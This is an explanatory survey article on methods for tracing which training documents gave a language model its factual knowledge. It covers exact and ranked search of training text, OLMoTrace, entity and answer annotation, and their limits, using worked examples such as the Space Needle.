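# Methods for tracing where a trained language model's knowledge came from

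## What does it mean to ask where a model's knowledge came from?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, most of them web pages, and picks up many facts in the process, but it keeps no record of which document supplied which fact. Methods that link a model's output to particular training examples are called training data attribution. Fact tracing is training data attribution applied to a single factual statement. *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyurek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and introduced its first benchmark.

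The Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle, was built for the 1962 World's Fair. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, stating this fact. The institute publishes the text it trained OLMo on, so the team could search all of it. Their tool, also called OLMoTrace, found ten documents containing OLMo's phrase word for word. It retrieves at most ten documents for any phrase, so there may be more. Amazon's Nova Pro also stated the fact when shown a photograph of the tower (*The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, 2025), but we can't find out where Nova Pro got it by searching OLMo's training text.

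Did OLMo get the fact from those ten documents? The search cannot settle that, because "where did it come from" can mean at least four things:

- Which training documents contain these words?
- Which training documents state the fact, in whatever words?
- Which training documents made the model more likely to produce it?
- Where in the network is the fact stored?

A supporting document states or entails the fact, while an influential document is one whose presence in the training data changed the model's prediction, whether or not it states the fact. Research on where a model stores knowledge is called localization, and it aims to identify the layers, neurons or connections on which recall depends.

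Two research communities use the word "attribution" for different tasks. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call one task corroborative (finding a source that supports an output) and the other contributive (finding a training source that helped cause the output).

### From documents to parameters

A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. Large models have billions of parameters.

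Training adjusts the parameters so that real text becomes more probable. The measure of failure is the loss. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a training document contains the Space Needle sentence and the model gives "1962" a probability of 0.1. The loss on that token is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. For a document d of T tokens, the loss is the average over all of them, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write as

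L(d) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The gradient contains one number per parameter, which describes how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient for a batch of documents and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The link between a fact and its source document is lost because the batch leaves only small changes spread across shared parameters, and every later batch changes the same parameters again.

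Developers train language models in stages, and a fact can enter at any of them. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual order: pretraining on a huge and varied collection, midtraining on a smaller and more specialized mixture, then post-training on an even smaller dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family, was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. Post-training then used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

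The Olmo 3 team released the data for every stage, along with the checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at different points in training. Few developers do this. As Barolo explains, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep the details of their training data private, and an "open-weight" model comes with its parameters but not necessarily its training text.

These models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Every position in the text has its own running list of numbers, and each layer adds two things to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

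hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ,

where hᵢˡ is the representation of token i after layer l, aᵢˡ comes from the layer's attention part and fᵢˡ from its feed-forward part. Attention reads from the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward part works on each position alone, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. So when OLMo is about to produce "1962", only attention can carry information from the words "Space Needle" to the position where the prediction happens.

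### Why the four answers differ

A page can contain the words of an answer without stating the fact. A list of souvenirs might include "1962 World's Fair" without any explanation of why the tower was built. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens by searching the training text of nanochat, a family of small open models, for answers to 3,610 questions from Google searches. For each question, they fetched up to 100 documents with BM25, a classical search score that favors documents containing the query's rarer words. The answer appeared in the fetched documents for 73.9% of the questions. The share fell to 66.2% when they counted only matches where a language model judged that the surrounding passage answered the question. One of the questions excluded by this check was about the subject of a Justin Bieber song. The expected answer was Rihanna, but the matching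 page mentioned her only as someone Icelandic artists had worked with.

A copied sentence can also change nothing. Suppose the model has already processed the Space Needle fact hundreds of times and gives "1962" a probability of 0.99 when yet another copy arrives. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient from a token carries a factor of 1 − p, which here is 0.01, so the new copy barely moves the prediction. It contains the words and states the fact, and a model trained without it would behave much the same. (Removing every copy is another matter.)

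Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted all exact copies of passages that a model could recite from the training data, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still recited about 40% of the passages. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages were predictable, such as number sequences.

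In the opposite case, a paraphrase teaches the model a fact but shares few words with the output, so a search for the model's exact words would miss it. An example would be "Seattle put up its famous tower as the showpiece of the exposition it hosted in 1962." Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of learning in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by inserting passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, into OLMo's pretraining every 100 steps. Each exposure raised the probability of the right phrase, even in test sentences that reworded the original, and the gain then faded as training moved on to other text. Some runs repeated one passage ten times, while others used a fresh paraphrase each time. Exact repetition produced a larger gain that faded faster, and both kinds of run ended up at a similar level.

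Other documents never state the fact but still make it a good guess. Plenty of text about Seattle mentions the fair and the year, and the Eiffel Tower was also built for a world's fair. Such co-occurrence, where two names or terms often appear together, could be enough for a model to produce the right answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ranked training passages by estimated influence and found likely examples. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was the biography of a California professor with the same first name. They suggest that such passages strengthen general expectations about names and common answers, which the model uses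 when it lacks the specific fact. The rankings are estimates, though, and some of the results are noise. The top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, for example, advertised a podcast about 1990s nostalgia.

Where a model stores a fact is a separate question from which text the fact came from. Causal tracing addresses the first question by adding noise to the model's representation of a subject, then restoring parts of the network to find the ones that matter. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), adding noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. This method can identify layers but not a source document, since quite different collections of text could leave the same association in the same place. Stored associations also don't correspond one-to-one with documents. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations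 in GPT* (2022), a model stores the step from the Space Needle to Seattle separately from the reverse step, though a single web page could easily have supplied both.

### What counts as knowing the fact

Before looking for the source of a model's knowledge, it is worth checking that the model has any. The usual test is whether it gives the right answer under several phrasings. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, make this precise. They put each question to the model eight times and compute the grade

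g = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. The model knows the fact if g is above 0.5 for every one of four questions, two that ask forwards and two that ask backwards. Forwards might be "What event was the Space Needle built for?" and backwards "Which Seattle tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair?"

The standard for *encoding* a fact is lower. The model gets the original passage up to the missing answer, and a grade above 0.5 on one such task is enough. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but failed to recall 25–33% unless they could reason before answering. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training text.

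Testing whether a model knows a fact requires several phrasings of the query, because a model can memorize a sentence without learning the fact in it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) draws this distinction, and in one of its experiments, adding an ellipsis to the query lowered recall from 98% to 95%. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) compiled 328 paraphrases covering 38 kinds of relation and found poor consistency in every model it tested. Those models are now old, but *Hallucination-R1* (2026) addresses the same problem, in which models answer a question correctly and then fail when it is reworded.

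*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge differently. It takes all pairs of one correct and one plausible wrong answer to a question, and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a classifier that reads its internal activity. The classifier's scores showed more knowledge in all three models tested, by a relative 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, they ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Tests that look only at a model's answers must therefore undercount what it knows. The phrasing test is still the more natural choice for fact tracing, which starts from something a model did produce.

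A model that answers consistently across paraphrases may still be guessing. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it can arrive at "Sweden" because it learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. Rewording the prompt leaves the name unchanged, so a guess based on it can stay the same too. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tested prompts about invented people, for whom there was nothing to recall, and still collected thousands of confident answers that held up across paraphrases. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an older model. Of these, 510 looked answerable from surface cues, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized them.

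Philosophers also exclude lucky guesses from knowledge, but disagree about why. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) contrasts Crispin Sartwell, for whom a guess is not a belief, with Robert Nozick, for whom it is a belief without justification. Fact tracing excludes guesses for a practical reason. If the model guessed, it didn't learn the fact from any document, but a search may still find a supporting document that had nothing to do with the answer. A simple control for the Space Needle is to ask the same question about Seattle's Smith Tower, which opened in 1914, or about a tower that does not exist. If the answer is still the 1962 World's Fair, the model is probably guessing.

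### Documents fetched at answer time

Many chatbots display links beside their answers. These usually come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches the web or a database, adds the results to the model's input, and has the model write an answer from them. The linked pages may have been published after the model was trained, in which case they could not have shaped its parameters. Fact tracing is concerned with the text that did shape them during training.

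OLMoTrace runs after the model has finished and has no effect on the answer, although it may look similar on the screen. Liu and colleagues, who built it, warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

An answer can draw on both the model's parameters and a passage supplied with the question. Gu and colleagues gave a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters the Google questions whose answers they had confirmed were in its training text. It got 19.6% exactly right on its own and 46.8% when given a passage containing the answer. On a second set of questions, also with a passage supplied, the models did better when the answer had appeared in training too. Questions whose answers appeared in training may be easier, but the result fits the idea that even a correctly cited answer depends partly on the parameters.

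### Who wants to know, and why

People who ask where a model's knowledge came from need different information. A publisher worried about copying cares first about the words. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite copyright and privacy as two reasons to establish whether a text was in the training data. An auditor may want to find the document that best supports a model's answer. *DataDignity* (2026) sets this task and makes it harder by adding decoy pages that stay on topic but lack the crucial facts.

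Correcting a model's error requires finding the training documents that influenced it. If OLMo dated the fair to 1964, we could catch the mistake with an encyclopedia, but as Worledge and colleagues point out, checking an output against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced it. Deleting a web page with the wrong date would help only if that page influenced the answer. Researchers who study how models learn also want to know which documents were influential, and often where in the model the knowledge is stored.

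Crediting authors is perhaps the hardest case. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists an emerging "data economy" among the field's applications, and any scheme for paying contributors would need to measure what each one contributed. Suppose a hundred local history sites all state the Space Needle fact. If deleting any one of them leaves the model's answer unchanged, a measure based on single deletions gives every site a share of zero.

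## What can be found by searching the training text for the model's words?

Searching the training text takes less work than any other way to start looking for a source. An exact search returns every place where a phrase appears word for word. A ranked search scores each document by how well it fits a query and returns the best ones, even if none of them contains the whole phrase. OLMoTrace, which found the ten documents about the Space Needle, uses exact search to find documents and ranked search to order them.

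### Exact search

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long, so exact search needs an index prepared in advance. One such index is the suffix array. Take the seven-word text "the fair opened and the fair closed". A suffix is everything from some word to the end, so this text has seven of them. In alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
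|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the fair closed |
| 2 | 7 | closed |
| 3 | 6 | fair closed |
| 4 | 2 | fair opened and the fair closed |
| 5 | 3 | opened and the fair closed |
| 6 | 5 | the fair closed |
| 7 | 1 | the fair opened and the fair closed |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 7, 6, 2, 3, 5, 1. Every phrase in the text begins some suffix, and sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other. A search for "the fair" starts at the middle row, row 4, which begins with "fair opened". "The fair" comes later in the alphabet, which rules out rows 1 to 4. The middle of the remaining rows is row 6, which begins with "the fair". Row 7 does too, and row 5 doesn't, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 5 and 1.

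Each look halves the number of rows left to search, so doubling the text adds only one step. Searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for open text collections totalling 5 trillion tokens. Their index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the array. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, their search engine, infini-gram, counts the occurrences of a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

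The main cost is storage. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by OLMoTrace's lead developer, puts the cost of storing a suffix array for Common Crawl at $560,000 a month. Common Crawl is the public archive of web pages from which most pretraining datasets come. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses the FM-index, a compressed index related to the suffix array that can be up to 27 times smaller. The project indexed 46 terabytes of text this way, including Common Crawl's data from the first three months of 2025.

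### Ranked search

BM25 drops the requirement that the words stand together. It goes through the words of the query and adds something to a document's score for each one the document contains. A common version of the formula is

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl)],

where the sum runs over the query words q, and

IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5)).

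Here f(q, D) is the number of times q appears in document D, |D| is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average document length. N is the number of documents and n(q) is the number that contain q, so IDF is larger for rarer words. The setting k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b, often 0.75, controls the penalty for long documents.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents with an average length of eight words, and the query is "Space Needle 1962". If "space" appears in 100 documents, "needle" in 10 and "1962" in 20, their weights are 2.30, 4.56 and 3.89. Now score these two:

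- "The Space Needle opened for the 1962 fair"
- "Office space, retail space, storage space to let"

The sentence about the Needle and the advertisement both have eight words, so their scores aren't adjusted for length, and a word that appears once adds exactly its weight. The sentence about the Needle scores 2.30 + 4.56 + 3.89, or about 10.7. The advertisement contains "space" three times, but three appearances count for only 3 × 2.2 / 4.2 = 1.57 times the weight, so it scores 1.57 × 2.30, or about 3.6.

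The formula does less well with a paraphrase: "Seattle put up its famous tower as the showpiece of the exposition it hosted in 1962." The only query word in this sentence is "1962", and the word's weight is multiplied by 0.71 because the sentence is twice the average length. The total score is 2.8, so the paraphrase ranks below the advertisement for storage space even though the paraphrase states the fact.

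Embedding search is meant to fix this by comparing meanings. A neural network trained to give related passages similar vectors converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The same network converts the query, and the search returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. This could bring the Seattle paraphrase near the top, but it could also bring up a page about the Eiffel Tower and its own world's fair, which is close in topic but doesn't state the fact. The network has to process every passage in the collection, and at large scale the lookup is usually approximate, so it can miss the best match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) is a compromise between embedding and exact search. It combines a suffix array with vectors for single words, so it can find phrases that keep the query's word order but substitute similar words. Searching a trillion tokens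 for a ten-token query takes it less than a second.

### How OLMoTrace works

OLMoTrace searches a finished answer for maximal matching spans, the longest runs of tokens that also appear word for word in the training data. A span can't run past the end of a sentence or line, begin or end in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match.

A 450-token answer has about 100,000 possible spans, and *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that looking up every one would take 20 minutes. OLMoTrace needs only roughly one lookup per starting position. For example, if the answer contains "the fair closed early" and the training data is the seven-word text above, the full phrase isn't in the data, but it would fall alphabetically between rows 6 and 7. The longest match must be in one of those two rows. Row 6 shares the first three words, so the match is "the fair closed". The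 lookups don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

OLMoTrace then discards most of the spans. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up, so it keeps 23 spans for a 458-token answer. It selects the spans with the lowest unigram probability, which is the product of the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data. Three tokens that each make up a thousandth of the data give a probability of one in a billion, while three that each make up a twentieth give one in 8,000. This method favors long spans and spans with unusual words. In one comparison, the team chose the longest spans instead, and the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant fell from 64.3% to 57.1%.

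For each surviving span, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, picked at random if more than ten match. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and excerpts from the same document into one entry. A merged highlight may therefore not appear in full in any one document (Liu 2025, *Going beyond open data*).

Finally, BM25 ranks the documents, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query. The developers compared this with ranking by embeddings, and people found the results about equally relevant, so they chose BM25, which doesn't need graphics processors. Both methods can only reorder documents that exact search has already found, and that search would have missed the Seattle paraphrase unless it shared some other phrase with the answer.

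Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 conversations with OLMo models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the system took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the spans and fetch the documents. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the documents for relevance from 0 to 3. The first document shown averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. If a grade of 2 or 3 counts as relevant, 63.3% of the first documents and 55.1% of the top five were relevant. For an earlier version of the system, a human expert's grades averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. GPT-4o's grades mostly agreed with the expert's (a correlation of 0.73).

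These grades measure how closely a page matches the question's topic. For a question on breast cancer symptoms, a page about cancer in general gets a 1 under the grading guide, and a page about a symptom specific to breast cancer gets a 3. A page could get a 3 and still contradict the answer.

At its launch in April 2025, OLMoTrace covered three models: two sizes of OLMo 2 and the smaller OLMoE. For the largest of them, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to post-training. The Allen Institute connected it to Olmo 3 in November 2025, and the institute's launch announcement gives the 32-billion-parameter Think model as an example. Researchers who want to run their own searches can use the public service documented in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, which lists indexes for the three launch models but none for Olmo 3. The known coverage is a handful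 of models from one institute, though the method would work for any model whose training text is available.

### What a match is worth

One of OLMoTrace's best results concerns the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which falsely claimed that its knowledge ended in August 2023. Its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. According to Liu, the tool found the later date in post-training examples, and the team then removed such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. These examples are a convincing explanation because the claim is specific, wrong and hard to arrive at any other way, but the evidence is circumstantial. A direct test would be to retrain the 13-billion-parameter model without those examples and see whether it still gave the date.

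In another case, OLMo was working on a competition problem and correctly calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same line of working appeared in its post-training data. The model may have memorized the line or done the arithmetic, and we would expect a match either way. This is one reason the developers warn against treating a match as a cause or a citation.

Common phrases cause problems more often. If OLMo writes that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", the matching document may be about somebody else. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* uses this example to explain why the tool ranks its documents.

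Ranking doesn't always help. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model for his own conference biography. The output falsely described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. None of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. One matched the words "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the", and another was the biography of a different software engineer. The claim about Cohere would have been interesting to trace, but the tool showed phrases that could have come from almost any biography.

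A match between a model's words and its training text means little unless it is longer than the matches that occur by chance. To measure chance matches, Liu, Min and colleagues took human writing from outside a collection of 360 billion tokens, removed documents from the collection that overlapped heavily with that writing, and measured how much of the writing still matched. At the median position, the previous six tokens appeared in the collection word for word, so six-token matches are common even in writing that was not copied from it. The training data of OLMo 2 is almost 13 times larger, so chance matches there should be longer.

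The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that matching can trace facts in particular. The researchers predicted each next token by finding the longest match for the preceding text in the collection and looking at what followed it. These predictions were right for 47% of tokens. The method was good at finishing common phrases and institution names once they had begun, but poor at factual recall, such as producing the first token of a name.

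A match of 50 tokens would be much stronger evidence of copying, but models seldom produce one. *Mimir* (2026) checked the output of a small language model against 141 million of its training documents and found only two matches that long under ordinary prompts. When the model was given the openings of training documents, the number of documents with such a match rose to 847, and many of the longer matches were number sequences, formulas or code. If OLMo learned a fact from one web page, we should usually expect a search to find a short match at best.

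### Small changes that break a match

Code makes it easy to test the effect of changing words, because renaming a variable changes the text but not what the program does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) cut fragments out of known source files, changed some of the names and checked whether OLMoTrace could find the original among 100,000 files. Each word that was longer than three characters and appeared more than twice had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string throughout the fragment.

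They compared it with their own system, HybridSourceTracker, which first uses an embedding model to convert the fragment into 1,024 numbers and fetch the 100 most similar files. A plagiarism-detection method called Winnowing then ranks those files. It strips out spaces and comments, divides the code into overlapping runs of five characters, converts each run into a short number and keeps a selection of the numbers as fingerprints. Files that share more fingerprints with the fragment rank higher. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints that include part of its name, so the others still match.

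The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, given as percentages. A fragment scores 1 if the correct file is ranked first, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over all fragments.

| Fragment length (tokens) | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
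| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A fragment of seven tokens rarely includes a changed name, so OLMoTrace can usually match all of it. Longer fragments contain more names, and each changed name splits the match in two. Many files contain the resulting short pieces, so the right file no longer ranks first.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace, because all of its fragments went through the renaming procedure and only half of HybridSourceTracker's did. Gurioli and colleagues call the OLMoTrace experiment preliminary. The difference in renaming probably explains little of the gap, though, since HybridSourceTracker's average score fell only from 72.6 to 68.6 when they raised the chance of replacing a name from 10% to 60%. A bigger reservation is that the fragments were cut from files rather than generated by a model, so the test measures how well each system recovers an edited text. Gurioli and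 colleagues also say that finding a similar file doesn't establish that a model memorized it.

Small changes can hide copied prose from an exact search too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how likely Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, was to reproduce a passage from the novel *Orlando*. The probability of a perfect copy was 0.0007. Allowing up to five small edits raised it to 0.41, and the differences were in punctuation. An exact search for the whole passage would miss nearly all of these copies, though OLMoTrace should still find the matching text between the punctuation changes.

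### When the search finds nothing

The search covers the whole index, so a count of zero for a single exact phrase reliably shows that this sequence of tokens isn't in the indexed text. But OLMo wrote "1962 World Fair", and a count of zero for that phrase wouldn't rule out a document that says "1962 World's Fair", because that is a different sequence.

Searching for two terms together finds more than searching for an exact phrase. For a query such as "Space Needle AND 1962", infini-gram looks for places where the two terms are within 100 tokens of each other, whatever the wording. A count of zero is less reliable for these queries, because when a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine checks a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and estimates the total. According to the documentation, even a simple query like "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason. A complete search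 would still miss a page that calls the Space Needle "Seattle's famous tower", unless someone had labelled the page with the entity it describes.

Ranked search, such as BM25 or embedding search, almost always returns results, because some document always has the highest score. "Nothing found" therefore means that a person or a language model read the top results and decided that none of them states the fact. This is stronger evidence that the fact is missing from the training text when they read more results and when the search handles paraphrase well.

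An empty search does not show that the model worked something out for itself. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace's settings to moral judgments that OLMo 2 made in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data in any language, and the matches were mostly in the model's reasoning, not its final decisions. The researchers see this as evidence against the idea that the model simply repeats memorized moral decisions. That is reasonable if repeating means copying word for word. But the model could have learned a judgment from an essay without reusing any of its phrases, and an exact search has very little to match in a verdict of a few words.

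## What does annotating the training data add?

Provenance annotation adds labels to training data, which can record the entities a text mentions, the questions it answers or the source it came from. With a label identifying the Space Needle, for example, a search could find pages that only call it "Seattle's famous tower". Entity and answer labels usually sit in a separate index that the model never processes. Source labels can be kept there too or put in the training text itself, as some researchers have done in the hope that a model would learn to cite its sources.

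### Labelling the entities in a text

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, then trained language models on the text. The labels were identifiers from Wikidata, a public database that gives every entity its own number. For example, the city of Buffalo, New York, is Q40435, and the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, are Q221626.

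Writers use "Buffalo" for both. The article on Josh Allen, who plays for the Bills, has examples of each:

| Words in the article | Entity | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| "Buffalo Bills" | The team | Hyperlink and entity linking |
| "his Buffalo tenure" | The team | Coreference |
| "the team" | The team | Coreference |
| "based in Buffalo, New York" | The city | Entity linking |

Hyperlinks are the most reliable basis for annotation because Wikipedia's editors add them by hand, but the site's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article. Entity linking covers later uses of a name. The model ReFinED compares the words around the name with short descriptions of the entities the name could refer to, and picks the closest match. Coreference resolution covers phrases such as "the team" and "he". The model Maverick groups the phrases in an article that refer to the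 same thing, and each group takes its label from any members that already have one.

Those members can disagree. One phrase for a hospital in the Allen article is "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital in Buffalo", which contains the name of the city as well. To settle such cases, the system adds up the scores for each candidate entity e to get a total s(e), then turns the totals into shares:

share(e) = exp(s(e)) / Σ exp(s(e′)),

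where the sum runs over all the candidates. If the hospital's total is 3 and the city's is 1, the hospital's share is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. A search can then ignore labels below some minimum. Gottesman and colleagues used 0.6 in their tests.

The researchers annotate each article before cutting it into chunks, the stretches of text that the model processes separately in training. The surname "Allen" in a later chunk therefore gets the right label even if the full name appears only in an earlier one. Each chunk's number also gives the training step at which the model processed it. A researcher could list every step that involved both the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, and compare the checkpoints saved before and after.

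Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took eight H100 graphics processors five days. At that rate, they would need more than 17 years to label the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches. Most web pages also lack Wikipedia's hyperlinks, although Gottesman and colleagues found that entity linking worked reasonably well without them.

A manual check of 112 labels found three errors (2.7%). In one, the system had identified George Kilroy, a member of an outlaw gang, as a science-fiction short story. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%. The check covered only labels the system produced, so it doesn't measure how many mentions the system missed.

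### How much better than searching for names?

To compare their labels with string search, Gottesman and colleagues retrieved chunks for 1,000 entities and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each chunk really mentioned the entity. Searching by label found more correct chunks than string search for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. Even in long lists of results, at least 97% of the chunks retrieved by label were correct.

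The labels had a precision of 97%, compared with 84% for a case-sensitive string search for an entity's full name alone. This is a fairer comparison than with the lowest string-search result, 27%, which came from a version that ignored capital letters and accepted every alias in Wikidata. For example, Buffalo's aliases include "City of Light", which is much better known as a name for Paris. The labels also found chunks that string search missed. For moderately common entities, they found at least 20 more correct chunks than the best string search in 40% of cases.

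Removing the coreference labels made little difference, which is surprising given how often writers use pronouns. This is probably because the test gave Gemini only a 130-character window around each mention, which is often too short to tell who "he" is. The comparison also left out embedding search, the obvious alternative for finding paraphrases.

### What entity labels reveal about learning

Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models on the labelled text, the largest with a billion parameters, and tested them on questions about entities of varying popularity. The best predictor of accuracy was the number of chunks that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. It did better than counts of either entity alone and Wikipedia page views, the usual measure of popularity. The models correctly answered 7.4% of all the questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often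 appeared in the same chunk. Three models from other developers showed a similar pattern, although their training data went well beyond Wikipedia.

Frequency only partly explained which facts a model learned or forgot. The team tested a billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and counted the facts it had gained and lost between tests. It learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in at most ten chunks since the previous test, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. Both learning and forgetting were more common for frequent facts. Some of this forgetting may be noise, because one correct answer was enough for a fact to count as learned. A model close to the borderline could pass one test and fail the next without much change in its parameters.

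The way an article names an entity may also affect how well a model learns facts about it. "Donald Trump", "the 47th president" and "he" can all refer to the same person. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the model did better on those whose subject and answer more often appeared together under their explicit names. The gap was smaller for less frequent facts and absent for the rarest, which always appeared with explicit names. This correlation doesn't show that explicit names help, because a sentence that names both entities in full may also be more likely to state the fact outright. Gottesman and colleagues propose testing the effect by replacing pronouns and aliases with full names and retraining the model.

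Co-occurrence also predicted how easily a prompt could override a fact. The researchers gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", then asked them to complete the same sentence. The models were less likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in the training data.

All of these counts treat a chunk as an occurrence of the fact if it mentions both entities. A chunk that mentions the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair in unrelated sentences would count the same as one that explains why the tower was built. To find documents that support the fact, someone has to check how the text relates the two entities.

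### Labelling the questions a text answers

*NanoKnow*, the search of nanochat's training text described earlier, includes that check. Gu and colleagues searched for the expected answer word for word, ignoring only capitalization and extra spaces. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then judged each match using up to 256 words of context on either side. They labeled a question "supported" if at least one document passed and "unsupported" otherwise.

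They did this for Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The accuracy figures below are for the official nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters, answering from memory.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 3,610 | 10,570 |
| Answer string found | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Supported | 66.2% | 70.9% |
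| Accuracy on supported questions | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy on unsupported questions | 0.8% | 1.5% |

In both sets, about one in ten questions with a matching string had only coincidental matches. The labels point to exact rows in the training files, so anyone can check them against the documents. The search index takes up 326 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as the text, but Gu and colleagues had to build it only once. Each new set of questions requires new searches and new checks by Qwen.

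The labels also give the number of supporting documents for each question. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. The search fetched only 100 documents per question, so the count can't exceed 100, and an answer that appears in 60 documents falls in the same group as one that appears in 60,000.

Accuracy did not rise with frequency in the smallest models, which have 561 million parameters. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models lack the capacity to memorize the answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the models are bad at answering questions. Even when given a passage containing the answer, they got fewer than 3% of the supported questions exactly right.

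### Does "unsupported" mean absent?

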